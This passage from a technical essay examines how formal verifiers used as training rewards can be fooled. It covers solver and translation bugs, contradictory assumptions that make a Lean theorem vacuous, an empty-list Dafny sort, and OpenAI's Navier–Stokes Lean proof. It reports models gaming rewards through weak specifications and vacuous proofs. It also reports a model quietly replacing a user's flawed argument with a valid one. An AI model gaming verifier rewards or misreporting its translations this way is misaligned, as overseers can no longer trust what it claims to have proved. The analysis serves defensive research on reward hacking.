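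Running a second kernel seems fast enough for many training pipelines, provided that they don't recheck the entire library for every attempt. nanoda took about 28 minutes with 80 parallel threads to check the proof's 17.4 million lines, or roughly 130 lines per second for each thread. At that rate, a 100-line proof would take less than a second, not counting the time to export it and load the library. con-leche checked the whole proof in only about three and a quarter minutes.

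The Riemann proof is a demanding test of whether the tools can handle a huge file. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would catch a false proof, because no check found anything wrong. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known kernel flaws in test copies of Lean, hide proofs that exploit those flaws in projects of similar size, and count how many of the proofs the same procedure detects.

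### Verifiers built on SMT solvers

Dafny, Verus and Nagini rely on much more software than just a small checker like Lean's kernel. A Lean kernel has several thousand lines of code, while Z3, the solver behind all three verifiers, has hundreds of thousands. Each verifier also has to translate programs into logical formulas for Z3, which Dafny does in two steps through Boogie.

An error in translation can produce a correct proof about the wrong program. For example, if a translator represented a 32-bit integer as an unlimited one, the solver could prove that adding 1 always gives a larger number. In the real program, adding 1 to the largest value might overflow and give a negative number.

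Contradictory background facts are even more dangerous, because a verifier accepts a goal once the solver finds that the facts rule out its negation. Suppose a faulty translation adds both f(0) = 0 and f(0) > 0 to the facts. Both can't be true, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" whatever the goal is, and the verifier accepts every program that includes them. A trainer can test for this by having the verifier try to prove False at various points in an accepted program. If it succeeds, either the facts contradict each other or the program can never reach that point. A failed attempt is only weak evidence that the facts are consistent, since the solver may have missed a contradiction.

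The solver itself can also be wrong. If it answers "unsatisfiable" for formulas that have a solution, the verifier wrongly accepts the program. The opposite error only makes the verifier reject a correct program.

Researchers look for both errors by generating formulas with known answers. For example, x > 3 has the solution x = 5, and y < 2 has the solution y = 0. If z stands for x + y, then x can be replaced by z − y, and the combined formula

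z − y > 3 and y < 2

must have a solution, namely z = 5 and y = 0. A solver that reports "unsatisfiable" has a soundness bug. In 2020, Dominik Winterer, Chengyu Zhang and Zhendong Su used this idea, with far more complicated formulas, to test Z3 and another solver, CVC4. They found 45 bugs that the developers confirmed, and most of them were soundness bugs. The count includes errors in both directions, and many of the formulas were unlike anything a program verifier would produce. It therefore shows that mature solvers give wrong answers, but not how often Dafny accepts a wrong program.

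A second solver can expose errors in Z3, but it receives the same formulas, so any translation error affects it too. Some solvers can also write a proof for a small program to check, which brings them closer to Lean's design. To check the translation, Gaurav Parthasarathy, Peter Müller and Alexander Summers built a version of Boogie in 2021 that produces a proof of its own correctness on each run, which the Isabelle proof assistant checks. This version covers only part of the Boogie language and does not cover the translation from Dafny into Boogie.

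The shortcuts that Ma's team and Tan found in training, weak specifications and unproved assumptions, did not require a bug in Z3. As trainers block these shortcuts, errors in the translator and solver will account for a larger share of the remaining false accepts. Ma's audit would not detect these errors because it inspects the model's program, not the formulas that Z3 receives.

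## Can a model earn the reward by proving the wrong statement?

A model can earn the full reward by proving a misformalisation, which is a formal statement that does not express what its author meant. Even a checker with no bugs will accept a valid proof of one.

### Assumptions that contradict each other

Suppose a school exercise gives two numbers with sum 5 and product 8 and asks for the sum of their squares. The expected answer is 9, because (x + y)² − 2xy = 25 − 16. A translator might declare x and y as real numbers. But (x − y)² = (x + y)² − 4xy = 25 − 32 = −7, and no real number has a negative square. No real x and y meet both conditions, so anything follows from them, including an answer of 1000:

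```lean
theorem sum_of_squares (x y : ℝ) (h1 : x + y = 5) (h2 : x * y = 8) :
    x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 = 1000 := by
  have h3 : (x - y) ^ 2 = (x + y) ^ 2 - 4 * (x * y) := by ring
  rw [h1, h2] at h3
  exfalso
  linarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]
```

The `have` line states an algebraic identity, and the `rw` line substitutes 5 and 8 into it. `exfalso` replaces the goal with False, which the last line derives from the fact that squares are never negative. Lean is right to accept the proof because no real numbers meet both conditions, so the theorem is vacuously true. If the translator had chosen complex numbers, the conditions would have a solution and only 9 would be provable.

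Trying to disprove each statement, as AlphaProof does, doesn't catch contradictory assumptions. The negation here is that some real x and y meet the conditions and have squares that don't add up to 1000. No real x and y meet the conditions, so the negation can't be proved, and the system proves the original statement instead. A better test replaces the conclusion with False and runs the prover on the result. DeepSeek used this test in 2024 to filter the translated statements for its first prover. If the prover succeeds, the assumptions are contradictory, but they may still be contradictory if it fails.

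An example that meets every assumption of a theorem shows that the assumptions don't contradict each other. For the complex version, (5 + i√7)/2 and (5 − i√7)/2 are such an example. Nobody can supply an example for some serious theorems, such as those about odd perfect numbers, because nobody knows whether an odd perfect number exists.

Contradictory assumptions are only one way for a translation to go wrong:

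| Fault in the statement | Effect on training | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A missing assumption makes it false | A sound checker never gives a reward | A proof of the negation |
| The assumptions contradict each other | Every conclusion earns the reward | A proof of False from the assumptions |
| It is true but easier than the original | The model earns the reward for less work | A comparison with the original text |

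The last fault is the hardest to detect automatically. For example, an exercise might be to show that n² − 6n + 9 is never negative, which requires noticing that it equals (n − 3)². If the translator declares n as a natural number, the whole expression is also a natural number, because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero (3 − 5 is 0). The proof then needs no algebra, since no natural number is negative.

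### How often translated statements are wrong

AlphaProof's translator got four in ten test statements wrong, and experts corrected 33 of the 150 statements in TaoBench. Dong and Ma found that 13 of 20 sampled LeanWorkbook statements were unprovable, but they sampled only statements their prover had not already proved, so the rate for LeanWorkbook as a whole is lower.

These figures count every kind of error together, but what matters for the reward is how many wrong statements are easy to prove. Suppose a set of 100 translated problems contains 60 faithful statements that the model proves in 1 per cent of attempts, 5 vacuous ones that it proves in 90 per cent, and 35 that it never proves. If the model attempts each statement once, it will prove an average of 0.6 faithful statements and 4.5 vacuous ones. As with false accepts, a few faulty statements can produce most of the rewards.

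Difficulty filters remove many vacuous statements by accident. The Goedel team dropped problems that its model solved in more than 75 per cent of attempts, which would exclude all five vacuous statements here. A vacuous statement would survive if its contradiction were hard enough to find that the model succeeded in, say, 20 per cent of attempts. Training on such statements would reinforce the search for contradictions.

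A prover could easily learn to test the assumptions for contradictions first, since the test takes little compute when they are consistent. A vacuous proof never uses the conclusion. Deriving False is not enough to identify one, because an ordinary proof by contradiction also derives False, after assuming that the conclusion is false. A team could measure the share of vacuous proofs on the same problems at successive checkpoints. A rising share would show that the prover was learning to look for faulty statements.

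### A sorting specification that omits the elements

Programmers face the same problem when a specification leaves out part of what they want. Dafny accepts this method, whose only requirement is that the output be in order:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The empty list has no two elements out of order, so the method meets its specification for every input. Obvious repairs leave smaller gaps, as the input [3, 1, 3] shows:

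| Requirements on the output | A wrong output that meets them |
|---|---|
| In order | [] |
| In order, same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order, same length, every value taken from the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| In order, same length, same set of values | [1, 1, 3] |
| In order, each value as often as in the input | None |

The last requirement takes one line in Dafny, `multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, but whoever writes the specification has to think of it. A single unit test with this input would catch all four wrong outputs, so tests can reveal that a specification allows too much.

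Models do find such gaps. Tan saw this in his first Dafny experiment and calls it specification hacking.

### Training a model to write specifications

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models on the reverse task, writing specifications for given Dafny code. They see this as half of a larger check, in which a verifier proves that the specification written from the code is equivalent to one written from the programmer's request in ordinary language.

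Writing specifications by hand is slow. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that two computer scientists need about 220 hours to annotate 50 entry-level programs. At that rate, their own 20,000 functions would have taken about 88,000 hours. Public sources yielded only about 1,200 usable Dafny programs, so the team had a language model translate Python functions into Dafny. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the specifications, Dafny checked them, and the pipeline allowed up to ten rounds of repair. People designed the prompts and spot-checked the results.

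They fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on this data and then applied reinforcement learning with Dafny's feedback. The models wrote no reasoning in ordinary language before their answers.

In this task, a useful reward has to measure how much a specification requires of the program, because acceptance alone is almost useless. The postcondition `true` holds for any program. The precondition `false` is worse, because no input satisfies it, so Dafny will accept any postcondition, just as Lean accepted an answer of 1000.

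One way is to compare it with a reference. Let P and Q be the reference's precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ the model's. The model's specification is at least as strong if

P implies P′, and P and Q′ together imply Q.

The first condition stops the model from excluding inputs that the reference allows, so a precondition of `false` fails. The second stops it from guaranteeing less about the result than the reference does. A verifier can try to prove both implications, so the comparison needs no human judge, although a good specification may look weak if the verifier times out.

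Suppose a method returns the largest element m of a non-empty array, and the reference guarantees only that no element exceeds m. A model that writes the same guarantee matches the reference. A model that adds "m is in the array" does better, because the reference alone would allow m to be a million when every element is below ten. A model that adds the precondition "the array has more than ten elements" fails the comparison, whatever it guarantees about m.

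Yan and colleagues sort outputs into four groups: syntax errors, valid syntax, verified by Dafny, and verified with a specification better than the reference. After fine-tuning, their models improved so much on DafnyBench that the researchers doubted whether it still measured progress. They built a harder benchmark, DafnyComp, by chaining together functions from programming exercises. The specification for a chain must account for how its functions interact. If one function subtracts 5 and the next accepts only non-negative numbers, the specification must require an input of at least 5.

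After fine-tuning, even the 0.5-billion-parameter model could write valid, verifiable Dafny and surpassed large proprietary models. Reinforcement learning then increased the share of superior specifications on DafnyComp, where the trained models beat every strong baseline. Yan and colleagues interpret this increase as a sign of a rudimentary ability to explore beyond the training examples. The increase is better evidence than a higher verification rate, since a model can raise that rate by writing weaker specifications.

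But "superior" means stronger than a reference that another language model wrote. In the largest-element example, a model's specification could match or even beat the reference and still leave out something important. The comparison therefore requires trusting the reference instead of the model's specification.

The reference also describes what the code does, not what the programmer intended. If a Python function skips the last element of a list by mistake, a faithful translation does the same, and a correct specification of that translation makes the mistake required behaviour. The larger check that Yan and colleagues propose could expose this, because a specification written from the programmer's request would differ. The check would work less well if one model wrote both specifications and misread the request and the code in the same way.

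### What OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof established

In September 2026, a proof passed Lean's check while people still disagreed about what it had settled. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems is whether smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. The official problem offers four statements to prove. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, in infinite space or in a repeating box. Under C and D, a smooth solution can fail to exist when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

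On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The proof constructs a fluid that starts at rest and whose speed grows without limit in a finite time, while its energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean.

One objection is that this is the wrong problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people mean the versions without an outside force when they speak of the Navier–Stokes problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls forcing the crux and takes OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of how the company rates the result. That inference is weak, because OpenAI states without reservation that statements C and D resolve the prize problem. The official wording supports OpenAI, since C and D are among the four statements,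 but the question about unforced fluids remains open.

A separate question is whether the Lean statement really expresses C and D. A small slip could make the theorem trivial. For a velocity field u with pressure p and viscosity ν, the force in the equations is

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − ν∆u + ∇p

Anyone can pick a velocity field that becomes infinite at time 1 and use this equation to calculate the force that produces it. That force is usually smooth before time 1 and becomes infinite at time 1. Statement C rules this out by requiring the force to stay smooth at all times. If a Lean statement required smoothness only before time 1, it would be easy to prove correctly, but the proof would not settle Statement C. This example is hypothetical, but reviewers have to rule out errors this small.

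*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports finding no announcement, as of 20 September, that anyone outside OpenAI had confirmed the match with C and D. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* lists this check as part of an unfinished review. Leonardo de Moura told Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that members of the Lean community had run the proof through checkers they built themselves, and that it passed. That result answers doubts about the kernel, but not about whether the statement matches C and D. NPR, in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), reported on 22 September that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from the 166-page manuscript.

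### Two different proofs

The dispute then moved to how the manuscript relates to the Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the two and found that the arguments differ. They accept that Lean shows the theorem is correct, but make no claim about whether the written proof is.

One difference between the manuscript and the Lean version is in Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution φ of an equation Nφ = F. To control m derivatives of φ, the manuscript uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean version uses m + 5. Both split F into waves labelled by pairs of whole numbers k. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, and four extra derivatives shrink it by a factor of about (1 + |k|)⁴, which leaves terms of size 1/(1 + |k|)³. The number of pairs at distance r from zero grows like r, so the sum behaves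 like the sum of 1/r² and is finite. The Lean proof uses terms with a fourth power instead, so it needs another derivative. Its estimate is therefore weaker than the manuscript's, but it was strong enough for the Lean argument, since Lean accepted the final theorem.

The second difference is in the proof that two solutions with the same data must agree. C requires that no smooth solution exist, so without this step it isn't enough to exhibit one solution that breaks down. The manuscript bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the two solutions. The Lean bound also involves how quickly that difference varies in space, and its proof uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare.

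In a much simpler example, GPT-6 Astra was given a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked to write that argument in Lean. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. The model returned a Lean proof that used the correct factorisation instead. Lean accepted it, and the theorem is true, but this did not show that the user's argument was valid.

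If a model that translates English proofs into Lean is rewarded only when Lean accepts the result, it earns the same reward for an accepted proof whether it translated the original argument faithfully, repaired it or replaced it. When the original argument is wrong, a faithful translation earns nothing. Bastounis and colleagues note that translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone must then check the second translation too.

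They also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. That rules out a method that works on every text, but it doesn't prevent experts from checking one particular statement, which is all the Navier–Stokes case requires.

According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the mismatch took two weeks of detailed checking to find, and OpenAI has confirmed it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), published about two months after the announcement, reports OpenAI's explanation that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Anders Hansen, one of the critics, also thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, so the remaining question is whether the written proof is correct too. The Clay Mathematics Institute's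 *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the problem as "apparently" settled and the institute's evaluation as deliberately unhurried.

### Does fixing the statement in advance solve the problem?

One answer to these difficulties is to have people write and review the formal statement before any model tries to prove it. The model then can't choose an easier claim, and a tool such as Comparator can confirm that the finished proof proves the reviewed statement. Review also takes much less work. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had to examine mathlib's definition of the hypothesis rather than 17 million lines of proof.

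Setting the statement in advance prevents the model from tampering with it but leaves any errors it already contained. Tan's model exploited specifications that were set before training, and machine-translated theorems are also set before the prover sees them.

Nobody can review every statement in a large training set. AlphaProof had about 80 million statements, and reading each for one minute would take 1.3 million hours, or more than 650 working years. Trainers can estimate the error rate by reading a random sample. If 40 per cent of statements are wrong, a sample of 400 will usually give an estimate within 5 percentage points of the true rate.

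Careful review is feasible for a single important theorem, but it can be slow. Tan recounts that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalise a result by the mathematician Peter Scholze, a team of experts spent a month translating just the statement of the key intermediate theorem into Lean. Reviewers have to follow every definition the statement depends on, because a familiar symbol may have an unfamiliar meaning, as subtraction does for natural numbers.

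Software can do part of this work once people have chosen the examples. For a sorting specification, a reviewer can use the verifier to prove that [1, 3, 3] is an allowed output for [3, 1, 3] and that [1, 1, 3] is not. Reviewers can also compare a specification with a program that already works. Amazon Web Services tests its Lean specification of Cedar, a language for access rules, against the Rust version it uses in production. When these tests find a disagreement, a person must decide whether the specification or the program is wrong.

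Keeping the statement fixed suits mathematics better than software. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that a mathematician who repairs a proof must keep the theorem, whereas many changes to a program also change its specification. If a shop adds a discount, for example, the old specification of the total price becomes wrong, and someone has to review the new one before a model can earn a reward for meeting it. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes a division of labour: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." For software, people would have to check the question again whenever the requirements change.
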